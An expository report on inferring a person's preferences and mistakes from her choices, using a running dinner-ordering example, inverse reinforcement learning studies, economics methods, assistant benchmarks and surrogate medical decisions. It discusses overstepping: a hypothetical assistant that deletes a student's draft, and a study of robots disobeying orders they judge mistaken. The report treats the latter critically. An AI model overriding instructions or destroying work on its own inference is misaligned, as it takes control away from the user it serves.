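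That same learner, which had no starting assumption, was the best at prediction. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's next moves, while the two methods that had inferred the rewards well predicted 62% and 64%. As in the road-crossing and overtaking tests, the method that predicted behaviour most accurately did not show what the person wanted.

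A neural network only approximates a planner, which makes the inferred rewards less accurate. For the person who planned perfectly, an exact optimal planner recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, compared with 86–89% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss far outweighs the benefit of learning someone's biases. Their figures support that for people who err systematically but without noise, since the exact planner still scored at least 87% for every such person despite wrongly assuming that they planned optimally. But for a person who was rational apart from random errors, it scored 9%. Whether learning the planner helps therefore depends on how people go wrong, which the learner doesn't know.

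The simulated people also had the same bias on every task. Mara may plan her work carefully but her dinners badly, and an assistant that learned how she plans from her calendar would then misinterpret her dinner orders.

### Two restaurants on the way home

An assistant that knows exactly how a person errs can learn more about their preferences than it could if the person were rational. Suppose Mara walks home past a mediocre restaurant, with an excellent one further on. If she plans well, she always walks to the excellent one, so the assistant never finds out whether she likes the mediocre one a little or not at all. If she is short-sighted and thinks only about the next street, she goes into the mediocre one whenever she likes it even slightly. An assistant that knows she is short-sighted can then infer from her stop that she likes it at least a little.

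An assistant that assumes she is rational but occasionally makes mistakes will instead conclude that she stopped because the first restaurant is nearly as good as the second.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found both effects in simulations, including one on a grid much like this street. They also simulated a driver who had one of four possible sets of preferences and had to merge between two other cars. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever the preferences were, so the observer typically gave the true set a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. That probability typically rose to 50% for a driver who planned only three steps ahead, because a driver who liked speed enough would leave the road to overtake. Chan and colleagues also prove that some irrational behaviour can fully reveal what a person wants in cases where rational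 behaviour reveals nothing about it.

But this benefit depends on the observer having the right model. In small, randomly generated worlds, an observer that mistook systematic errors for noise could end up worse off than if it had never watched. For example, an assistant that starts by giving four possibilities 25% each would be worse off if, after watching Mara, it gave the true one only 1%.

Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student underestimated how long the work would take. An assistant that instead attributes the lateness to an excessive desire for immediate pleasure may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

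A model of someone's irrationality can be useful without being perfect. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed the person's mistakes were random. So did an observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. These results look more hopeful than Shah and colleagues' because Chan and colleagues gave the observer an exact planner and measured how much it could gain from modelling the bias, while Shah and colleagues measured how much of that gain a neural network could capture. Both studies used only simulated people. The irrational ones who revealed more than rational people did also came from the best of a range of settings, and an assistant can't choose Mara's biases.

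### What economists fix in advance

Economists faced the same problem earlier in *dynamic discrete choice*, where they infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions, such as whether to keep reading a serialised novel. Their models have three unknowns: the person's rewards, her beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much she discounts the future. They usually assume that she chooses the best option given all three.

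Even so, there is far too much to estimate. Suppose Mara faces ten kinds of evening and three dishes. Her choices provide 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities on each kind of evening must add up to one. The model has 30 unknown rewards, 270 unknown beliefs about which kind of evening will follow, and a discount factor, or 301 unknowns in all. Economists therefore fix some parts in order to estimate the others. Rawat and Rust describe several ways to do it:

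| What the researcher fixes | What the choices then reveal |
|---|---|
| Beliefs, discounting, and the reward of one "anchor" option in each situation | All the other rewards |
| Beliefs, discounting, and a formula for the rewards with only a few unknowns | The unknowns in the formula |
| Rewards, and a simple form for the beliefs | Beliefs |
| Beliefs, and certain restrictions on the rewards | Discounting |

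Researchers usually specify people's beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that the beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption rules out false beliefs before anyone looks at the data. Some newer methods never model beliefs explicitly, but Rawat and Rust point out that they make the same assumption implicitly.

Fixing the rewards in advance works best where the goal is obvious, which is rarely true of everyday choices such as what to eat for dinner. In one study, researchers assumed that professional tennis players care only about winning the game. That let them infer what servers believed about their chances when aiming in different directions, and they attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs.

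Anchors are easier to find but easy to get wrong. In Mara's case, the anchor might be that skipping dinner is always worth zero. In Lee and colleagues' study of serialised fiction, it was that a reader gets nothing more after giving up on the story. Suppose α is 1 and Mara orders curry instead of skipping dinner on 88% of evenings, whether or not she has been on a night shift. Curry is then worth 2 points more than no dinner on both kinds of evening, so the anchor sets its value at 2. But if skipping dinner after a night shift is really worth −3, curry is worth only −1 on those evenings. The model still correctly predicts how often she orders curry, but an assistant relying on it would have no reason to help her swap a night shift, although each swap would improve her evening by 3 points.

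The two fields also explain randomness in choices differently, although their formulas for choice probabilities are the same, with α as the reciprocal of the economists' measure of noise. Economists assume that Mara always picks the best dish and only seems erratic because she knows something the observer doesn't, such as who is coming to dinner. In inverse reinforcement learning, the noise may instead be her own error. A low α is consistent with both explanations, as it was with the robot arm.

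Rawat and Rust conclude that researchers can't recover a unique set of rewards and beliefs without strong assumptions, which are hard to check. Still, some predictions are the same under every account that fits the behaviour. If the assistant only needs to know whether Mara will go to the market next Sunday, it doesn't have to know whether she enjoys it. And in two field experiments that Rawat and Rust mention, a model estimated on people who experienced no change accurately predicted how others responded to one.

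In their survey, Rawat and Rust also find relatively little work on how to tell whether someone does badly because she can't work out the best option or because her beliefs are irrational. In this report's terms, the first cause is incapacity and the second is a false belief.

### What stays confounded

Which of the five causes an assistant can separate therefore depends on what it is prepared to assume about Mara:

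| What the assistant assumes | What her behaviour still can't separate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how she chooses | All five causes, or even liking from loathing | The four Maras |
| She does better than chance by her own standards | All five causes | The first chicken dish |
| She chooses well given her beliefs, which may be wrong or unsure | False belief or uncertainty about the facts from complexity or changed preferences | Nadia and Oskar |
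| She knows the facts and her preferences are stable, but she may choose badly | Incapacity from complexity | A preselected dish that she either settles for or likes when tired |
| The assistant knows her goals, but not her beliefs or how she plans | False belief from incapacity | Lunar Lander players who misjudge the speed or react too late |
| She knows the facts and her own mind, and errs only at random | Complexity from changed preferences, if the missing variable and the date divide her orders in the same way | Guests on each of the last five evenings |

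The last row omits uncertainty about what Mara wants only because the assistant has assumed there is none. Without that assumption, her choices can waver in exactly the same pattern whether she has no ranking or is still working out what hers is.

The lower rows leave fewer causes to confuse, mostly because the assistant has ruled out the others in advance. That is dangerous when the real cause is one it ruled out. If the assistant adopts the assumptions in the last row and Mara has misread the menu, it will wrongly conclude that her tastes are more complex than it thought or that they have changed. Each further order she places under the same misunderstanding will make it more confident.

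## What evidence helps to tell the causes apart?

Whether Mara has misread the menu or has come to like meat, she will keep ordering the chicken as long as the menu stays the same. The assistant can learn more by changing something and watching what she does, or by asking her.

### "This is real chicken"

Suppose that after the first chicken order, the assistant gives the five causes the starting probabilities in the table below. Over the next two weeks, Mara orders the dish several more times. The assistant then tells her, in a line at the top of her screen, that the dish is real chicken, and she orders it again. All the probabilities here are invented.

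| Cause | Start | Chance that she reorders repeatedly | After the reorders | Chance that she still orders it with a plain label | After the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Changed preferences | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| False belief | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Incapacity | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

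To update a row, the assistant multiplies the row's probability by the chance of what it saw if that row's cause were the right one, then divides by the sum of all five products. For false belief, the product is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The five products add up to 0.44, so the updated probability of false belief is 0.20 / 0.44, or about 0.45.

The reorders make three of the causes less likely. If Mara ate chicken only when she had guests, she would not order it so often. If she had been trying things out, she would have moved on, and if she had been tired, she would have taken whatever the app preselected that night. But false belief and changed preferences predict the reorders equally well, so their ratio stays at five to three. If she kept reordering for a year, the probabilities of the other causes would approach zero, leaving the assistant at 62.5% for false belief and 37.5% for a change in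 preferences.

Mara's choice after reading the label helps to tell changed tastes from a false belief. She is nine times as likely to order the dish at that point if her tastes have changed as if she had held a false belief. She ordered it, so the odds now favor changed tastes by 5.4 to 1. If she had stopped ordering it instead, the probability of a false belief would have risen to 0.73.

This only works if Mara reads the label. If the print is so small that she would still order the dish half the time when mistaken, the final probabilities are 0.39 for change and 0.36 for false belief. The calculation also assumes a single cause. Mara might have both misread the menu and stopped minding meat, in which case she would order the dish despite the label and the assistant would never find out that she had been mistaken.

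The chances in the table are assumptions about how Mara would behave under each explanation. The theorem about planners and rewards implies that no one could infer them from her orders alone.

### Doughnuts, noodles and a longer way round

Evans and colleagues calculated such chances from a model of how a person plans. Their model describes a person by five things: what she values (U), what she believes about the world (p), whether she discounts the future and foresees her own lapses (Y), how steeply she discounts (k), and her choice precision (α). Each combination of the five is one candidate explanation, θ, and the observer updates all of them together:

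P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away keeps 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now instead. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 today) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23).

Each restaurant on the map has two values, one on arrival and one a step later, so the model can represent food that people enjoy and then regret. Suppose the doughnut shop is worth 10 on arrival and −6 afterwards, while the vegetarian café is worth 3 and then 9. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it.

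| Where she is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 | 3/6 + 9/7 = 1.8 |
| At the doughnut shop's door | 10/1 − 6/2 = 7 | 3/3 + 9/4 = 3.25 |

A naive walker sets off for the café but ends up eating a doughnut, although without discounting she values the café at 12 and the doughnut at 4. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

Evans and colleagues gave every combination on a grid of values the same initial probability, then had a computer go through them all. For a walker who goes into the doughnut shop on the way to the café, the result was that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, since she set off towards it, but not so much more that she could walk past the shop. The longer route has another possible explanation, because it passes a closed noodle shop.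 Someone who loves noodles and thinks the shop is open would also go that way, then settle for the café.

Three experiments compared the model with people. In the first, the 120 people who knew the walker's habits said the walker took the doughnut path because of temptation. They thought avoiding temptation explained the longer route better than wanting variety or liking long walks did.

In the second, 31 people explained the doughnut path without that background, and 40 explained the longer route. For both paths, the model's three highest-scoring kinds of explanation were the same as people's. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation for both the model and people. Temptation explains these paths only if the values fall within a narrow range, and the calculation lowers the score of an explanation that needs such a coincidence.

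The third experiment is the most relevant to an assistant with a long record of orders. Fifty people saw three walks by the same figure, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. Counting visits suggests that the figure prefers doughnuts. A model without temptation gives the same result, because it can only account for the café visit as noise. The full model, which includes temptation, gave a 59% probability that the figure preferred the café, and 54% of the human judges thought so too.

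That majority is small. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14. With either margin, the true split could be even. The result shows that many people don't go by the count, but it is weak evidence that most favour the café.

Agreement with human observers shows that the model explains behaviour roughly as people do, which is useful to an assistant that has to explain itself to Mara. It doesn't show that the explanations are true. The walker was a drawing with no favourite restaurant, so there was no true answer for the model or the judges to find. A real person does have preferences, and observers can agree about them and all be wrong, as Mara's friends might be. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as one of two priorities for further work.

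### Would she bet on it?

For beliefs, one such standard is what a person will put money on. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose a method with three steps:

1. Assume as little as possible about what the person wants, often only that she prefers more money to less whatever happens. Her bets then show what she believes.
2. Compare those beliefs with the real odds.
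3. If they differ, look for a theory of the mistake that also explains what she does elsewhere, and use it to work out her preferences.

The bets can measure a belief exactly. Draw a number r at random between 0 and 1. If the person bets on an event and it happens, she wins $1 with probability 1 − r. If she bets against it and it doesn't happen, she wins $1 with probability r. Someone who gives the event a probability of p does better by betting on it when

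p(1 − r) > (1 − p)r

which simplifies to p > r. The value of r at which she switches sides is therefore her probability.

A bet on whether a stranger who ate the mussels will be ill tomorrow distinguishes Nadia from Oskar, whose refusals looked identical. Nadia will switch at a probability of 0.4 and Oskar at about zero.

Köszegi and Rabin give the example of a person betting on a fair coin. After six heads in a row, she bets as if tails had a probability of 0.55, and after six tails, as if it had a probability of 0.45. It is much more plausible that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads, than that she enjoys betting on whichever side hasn't come up lately. Once we know about this mistake, we can infer her preferences from choices that would otherwise be puzzling. If after six heads she asks for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads,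 she prefers blueberries, because she assigned them to the outcome she thinks is more likely.

The same is true when the stakes are bigger. Fiona and Giles both value an amount of money at its square root, a standard way to represent caution, but only Fiona commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks tails is more likely after a run of heads. After six heads, she prefers $9 on heads and $11 on tails to $11 on heads and $9.20 on tails, while Giles prefers the second option. An observer who assumes that both know the odds will find Fiona erratic, because her choices shift with the last few flips. Once the observer allows for her mistake, her taste for risk turns out to be the same as Giles's.

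People can also bet on their own choices. Before choosing, a person attaches a small payment to one option and collects it only if she picks that option. If she always bets that she will exercise, always watches television instead, and would commit herself to exercising if she could, she has overestimated her self-control. Mara could place such a bet on Sunday about Friday's lentils. The payment has to be too small to change what she does, or she might bet on the lentils to give herself a reason to cook them. This is a real problem when choices vary, because someone who watches television three times in four may still bet on exercise to motivate herself. Köszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to measure beliefs in such cases.

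Another of their cases shows that detecting a mistake may not be enough to correct it. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics and would choose that now, but during labour she asks for them. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or she may have wanted a natural birth all along but been unable to go through with it, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. Her prediction was wrong either way, so the error alone doesn't show whether she should be given anaesthetics.

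Bets also mislead when the person already has a stake in the outcome. An investor who would be poor if the stock market fell would need money more then, so she may bet on a fall without expecting one. Mara's case has a more practical problem. If the assistant asks her to bet on whether the chicken is real chicken, she will look at the menu again, so asking has much the same effect as telling her.

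Some economists object that any such method relies on assumptions that nobody can observe. Köszegi and Rabin reply that the ordinary method does too. For example, if someone always picks cake over a painful death, her choices don't rule out that she would be happiest if somebody imposed the death on her without offering the cake.

### Six ways economists look past a choice

Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that a choice may not reflect a person's real interests. She accepted a default, the problem was hard, she had little experience of it, someone was marketing to her, or the costs and benefits came at different times. The night-shift chicken has the first two. For such cases they describe six methods, none of which they consider sufficient alone. The examples are Mara's:

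| Method | How it would work for Mara | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Fit her tastes and her errors together, then keep only the tastes | The model of her errors is wrong |
| Active decisions | Remove the preselected dish, so that she has to pick one | She has no preference, and picks arbitrarily |
| Asymptotic choice | Give more weight to what she orders once she knows a restaurant well | She never tried the dish she would have liked best |
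| Aggregated revealed preferences | Look at what she orders most often, so that slips cancel out | Her slips all go the same way |
| Reported preferences | Ask her what she wants and how sure she is | She answers to make an impression |
| Informed preferences | See what she orders after learning about the food, or ask an expert | The "education" was advertising |

Structural estimation resembles what Evans and colleagues did with the doughnuts, but adds an explicit second stage in which the researcher states which parts of the estimate deserve respect. The researcher might accept the person's attitude to risk but leave out her present bias, a choice that can't be determined from the data.

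Aggregation is the easiest method to apply to a long record, but also the easiest to misuse, because it cancels out random errors but not errors that lean one way. If Mara slips at random on one order in ten, the dish she wants will still be her most frequent order after a hundred orders. But if she is exhausted on sixty of those evenings and accepts the chicken the app always preselects, chicken will be the most frequent, with at least sixty orders, even if she prefers another dish. Beshears and colleagues suspect that employees' large holdings of their employer's stock are a one-sided error of this kind. Averaging over different people adds another problem, because people differ in their real preferences as well as their mistakes.

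Beshears and colleagues would give some weight to what people say about themselves, without taking it at face value. Economists have traditionally dismissed such statements. For example, most American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried in the previous year but failed after stopping for at least a day. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they smoke because, all things considered, they want to.

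Beshears and colleagues find people's statements particularly useful for telling confident decisions from confused ones. In one experiment on index funds, people who chose cheap funds tended to be more confident in their choice than people who chose expensive ones. Low confidence may therefore mean that the person was uncertain or found the decision too hard. But asking about confidence won't reveal a false belief, because if Mara is sure that "chicken" means soya, she would say she is confident in her order.

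### Which test separates what?

A useful test changes one thing that the remaining explanations disagree about and leaves everything else alone. These are the main ones for Mara's order:

| Test | What the assistant does | What it separates | Needs her cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the information | Says plainly that the dish is real chicken | False belief from changed preferences | No, but she has to notice |
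| Vary the time | Offers the same choice again weeks later, on a rested evening | Changed preferences from brief incapacity, a craving or a trial | No |
| Vary the difficulty | Shows a shortlist with nothing preselected | Incapacity from complexity and changed preferences | No |
| Vary the context | Offers smallholding and factory-farmed chicken, with and without guests | Complexity from changed preferences | No |
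| Compare with statements | Asks what she wants and whether she used to want something else | Complexity from changed preferences, and settled from unsettled wants | **Yes** |
| Offer a small bet | Asks her to bet on a fact, or on her own next choice | False belief from unusual tastes, including false beliefs about herself | **Yes** |

The test to run next depends on which causes are still likely. After the plain label, changed preferences had a probability of 0.56 and complexity 0.19. Another label would add little evidence, but a factory-farmed chicken dish would add more. Suppose Mara would order it nine times in ten if her tastes have changed and once in ten if she objects only to factory farming, and that the chances under the other causes are the same as for the label. If she orders it, the probability of changed preferences rises to 0.83 and that of complexity falls to 0.03.

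A test can also change more than one thing at once. A shortlist with a photograph and a description of each dish makes the decision easier and also supplies information. If Mara then switches to the aubergine, the assistant learns that the shortlist helped, but not whether she had been tired or mistaken. Waiting doesn't distinguish a changed preference from a false belief or a lasting incapacity either, since all three persist.

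Asking Mara is often simpler than any of these tests. As with Lang's lapsed vegetarian, one sincere sentence can distinguish complexity from change, while doing so from orders alone could take months. But Mara can report only what she is aware of. She can't tell the assistant that she misread the menu if she hasn't noticed, and she may not know that she takes the first dish on the screen whenever she has been up all night. The tests in the first four rows cover much of what she would leave out.

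### Do today's assistants ask?

Language-model assistants don't ask users many questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing details, with 100 sessions per model and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work.

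Newer models still ask too little. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 phone tasks for one invented user with a history of 3,051 recorded events. An assistant could infer some of the missing details from that history, such as the user's usual restaurant, but had to ask for others, such as how many people were coming tomorrow. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right for the user in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for about 44% of the details that only the user could supply. Adding a separate stage for questions raised both figures but also produced more questions that the user shouldn't have had to answer.

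A few of these tasks resemble mismatches. In one kind, the user had mostly chosen window seats on past flights but had recently chosen aisle seats, and the assistant was supposed to follow the recent pattern. In another, the user explicitly asked for something that went against a habit.

Some preferences don't exist until the person sees an option. *ACCORD* (2026) gives the example of a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates and wants them as soon as the assistant mentions a shoe that has them. Asking about existing wishes would not have revealed this preference, and the same is true for a person who is unsure of her own tastes. In simulated shopping and travel booking, five models met such preferences least often in shopping, where their average scores were between 0.09 and 0.30 out of 1. No model satisfied every preference in as many as 30% of cases. Telling the models to consider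 before each step whether they were unsure of the user's wishes didn't consistently help. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and in both this benchmark and iPrefBench another language model simulated the user, whereas real users are less orderly.

False beliefs are harder to ask about, and assistants often miss them. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between programmers and coding assistants. They judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or wrong for what the user was trying to do, and the assistant recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. In a typical example, a user sees an error about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment.

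Ruan and colleagues then constructed 390 cases in which the request rests on a false belief. They asked each model either simply to help or to first work out what the user believed and use that in its answer. The second instruction raised the score for GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions from about 24 to 37 out of 100, while step-by-step reasoning without attention to the user's beliefs raised it much less. Ten turns of earlier conversation raised the score to 68. Models that were given another user's beliefs produced worse solutions on average, so a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than no diagnosis.

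A language model wrote the cases and another scored the answers, although human raters mostly agreed with the scores. The larger limitation is that all 390 users were mistaken. A model that treated every request as the result of a false belief would do well on this test, but it would annoy Mara on the night she knowingly orders chicken. *When and What to Ask* (2026) covers slightly more cases, with separate sets of questions for missing information and for users who confidently state something false.

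A model can work out a person's beliefs correctly and still make a poor decision. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, gave models stories in which five people had to schedule meetings and only some of them heard about a change. In matched cases, Claude Opus 5.5 identified everyone's beliefs correctly, but only 67.9% of its plans were the best available given what the relevant person knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost no gap on the scheduling task. An assistant would make the equivalent mistake if it realised that Mara thinks the chicken is soya and ordered it for her anyway.

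Some belief tests may measure keeping track of events more than reasoning about beliefs, so high scores need careful reading too. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that scores rose substantially when a separate program kept track of who did what in each story. Keeping track of events is still useful, since an assistant that forgets when the restaurant changed its menu can't work out what Mara last knew about it.

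An assistant can also mistake its own suggestion for a user's preference. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggests audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user ignores this and asks when her passport expires. The memory system still stores the suggestion as her preference, and all four assistants tested follow it the next time she wants an audiobook. If she then picks a celebrity recording, her choice will contradict a stored preference that she never expressed. The assistant should therefore check whether she ever expressed the preference before it considers any of the five causes.

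## What should the assistant do when the person cannot be consulted?

Mara has boarded an eleven-hour flight and switched off her phone. She wants dinner waiting when she gets home, but she forgot to say which dish. The kitchen closes before she lands, so the assistant has to choose without her.

A flight only postpones the assistant's questions. With advanced dementia, Mara could still answer some of them, but if she were permanently unconscious or dead, she could answer none. Each condition removes different tests for telling the five causes apart:

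| Test | Out of reach for some hours | Lost capacity | Will never answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the information | Has to wait | Fails if she can't understand or remember the label | Gone |
| Vary the time | Has to wait | Helps only if her condition comes and goes | Gone |
| Vary the difficulty | Has to wait | Still works for simple choices, such as two plates side by side | Gone |
| Vary the context | Has to wait | Still works for simple choices | Gone |
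| Compare with statements | Old statements only, until she is back | Old statements, and what she says or shows now | Old statements only |
| Offer a small bet | Has to wait | Gone | Gone |

When a person cannot be consulted, the assistant has to rely on what she said in the past. What a person with dementia says today is also evidence, but it shows what she wants now, which may differ from what she would have decided before she fell ill.

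### Dinner for an unknown reason

Mara ordered the chicken again after the assistant told her what it was, so the most likely explanation is that her preferences have changed. The assistant can send the curry that its old model favours, the chicken, or a mushroom risotto that she would find acceptable whatever the explanation. The losses in this table are invented, and show how much worse each dish is for her than the best dinner she could have had.

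| Cause | Probability | Curry | Chicken | Risotto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.19 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Changed preferences | 0.56 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Uncertainty | 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| False belief | 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Incapacity | 0.05 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| **Expected loss** | | **2.89** | **2.10** | **2.00** |

For the bottom row, the assistant multiplies each loss by the unrounded probability of its cause and adds the results. The risotto has the lowest expected loss by a small margin, although chicken would be perfect under the most likely cause. A false belief has a probability of only one in ten but accounts for about half of the chicken's expected loss, because serving meat to someone who thinks it is soya carries a loss of 10 points.

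The risotto's expected loss is only 0.10 points lower than the chicken's, so any extra loss above that reverses the result. If the risotto takes half an hour longer to arrive and the wait adds a loss of 0.5 points for Mara, the assistant should send the chicken. Repeating a stopgap can also make it worse. If Mara were out of reach for a week and each risotto's loss were 0.03 points higher than the last one's, chicken would be the better choice from the fifth night. The result depends just as much on the invented losses. If eating meat by mistake were a loss of 8 points for her instead of 10, the chicken's expected loss would fall to 1.90.

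The best dish also depends on which tests the assistant ran before Mara left. Before the label test, the curry was best, with an expected loss of 1.59 against 5.41 for the chicken. If she had later ordered the factory-farmed dish as well, the chicken's expected loss would have dropped to 0.69, and the assistant wouldn't have needed a stopgap.

When she lands, the assistant should tell her what it sent and why. It should also record the risotto as its own choice, not hers.

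### Her last instruction or the model?

Now suppose Mara did leave an instruction, "chicken, please", but the assistant is still fairly sure she would be better off with the curry.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare two robots that repeatedly face this kind of conflict. In each round a person gives an order, making random mistakes as the choice rule predicts. One robot always obeys. The other estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far, including the latest, and does what is best by that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that if the second robot's assumptions are right and it makes the best use of them, it does at least as well on average as the first in every round. Using many orders helps because the random mistakes in them largely cancel out. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes.

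The robot can benefit from its model of the person's preferences only if it sometimes disobeys her. If she makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn her preferences from her orders.

All this assumes the model is sound. In simulations where the person's preferences depended on ten features, robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the right model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Using the wrong value for choice precision did no harm to a robot that picked the preferences that best fitted the person's orders, because the error only rescales those preferences. It could mislead a robot that also gave weight to its initial beliefs.

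A small calculation shows how little doubt about the model it takes to make obedience the better policy. Suppose the assistant starts out 95% sure that the curry is better for Mara, her instructions name the better dish nine times in ten, and an error in either direction costs the same. After she asks for chicken, the odds still favour the curry:

0.95 × 0.1 to 0.05 × 0.9, or about 2 to 1

But the model may lack something that matters tonight, in which case its 95% prediction is no better than a coin toss. The assistant should follow the instruction if it put the chance of such a gap above one in nine before Mara asked for chicken. Her request makes a gap more likely, because surprises are more common when the model is faulty. A chance of one in nine beforehand becomes about 31% afterwards. Few assistants could be confident enough in their model to overrule her.

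Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to check for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether each order would be the best one under any set of preferences it can represent. If too many orders fail this test, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. For example, if Mara picks a dish that is more expensive, slower and spicier than another, and the assistant knows she minds all three, no set of preferences it can represent explains her choice. In the simulations, robots with the check did better than robots without it when features were missing, and no worse when none were missing.

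The theory assumes that preferences never change and that the person gives a new order every round. Mara can't give new orders from the plane, so her last instruction gets older while her circumstances change. "Chicken, please" is enough to decide tonight's dinner, but it is poor evidence of what she would want after a month in hospital. An instruction also deserves less weight if someone else may have given it. Milli and colleagues note that a self-driving car should let its owner take over in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

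### How hospitals decide for a patient

Hospitals often have to act for people they can't consult. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that between a quarter and a third of adult hospital patients lack capacity when someone has to make a key decision about their treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the usual order of priority:

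1. If the patient left an *advance directive*, follow it. This is a set of instructions that she gave while she had capacity, such as "do not prolong my life if I am permanently unconscious".
2. If she left none, use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as she would have decided, judging by her past choices and values.
3. If nobody knows enough about her values, or she never had capacity, act in her *best interests*, which means choosing what would be good for her.

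The first two standards rest on respect for the patient's autonomy, and the third on concern for her welfare. In practice, the best-interests standard has tended to mean what a reasonable person would want, such as comfort and freedom from pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it should often be more personal. A child may be unable to compare two operations but care deeply about dancing, and a good decision would take that into account. But her wishes alone wouldn't decide it, because she may not realise that something she wants would destroy other things she values.

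Funer and Hempeler put directives first because a directive is direct evidence of a preference the patient actually formed and is also an act of self-determination. They cite the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". When Mara tells her assistant never to send meat while she is away, she is making a decision as well as providing evidence of her tastes.

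However, directives often fail in practice. Many patients never write one, and those who do may word it too vaguely for the decision that comes up. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' medical records agreed with their expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. An earlier instruction likewise doesn't help an assistant that can't find it when it's needed.

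### How well do relatives guess?

Without a directive, the decision usually goes to a relative or another *surrogate*, someone who decides on the patient's behalf. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed studies of how well surrogates do this in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The 16 studies covered 2,595 pairs of people and 151 situations, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*

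*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63–72%). Their accuracy was 79% for questions about the patient's current health and 58% for questions about dementia. The dementia figure is close to chance, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far in saying that surrogates do no better than chance.

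Talking about the subject beforehand seems to help less than one would hope. The 2006 review found that a single informal conversation didn't improve surrogates' predictions. *I Wish I Knew* cites research finding that discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

People who decide for someone else may make errors partly because they use themselves as a guide. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would choose much as they did. But *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some apparent errors come from differences in how much risk people accept, rather than from misjudging the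 partner's wishes.

None of these studies could compare a surrogate's decision with what an incapacitated patient wanted at the time, because nobody can find that out. A patient's earlier answers may also be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences stayed stable, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. So a surrogate who perfectly remembers what a patient said five years ago could still be wrong.

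### When dementia changes what someone wants

The usual order of priority works best for unconscious patients, who have no present wishes that could conflict with their earlier ones. It is harder to apply to patients with dementia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who values her intellect above all and asks that nobody prolong her life if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Once she has the disease, she no longer cares about her intellect, but she enjoys gardening and music and seems to have good reasons to go on living.

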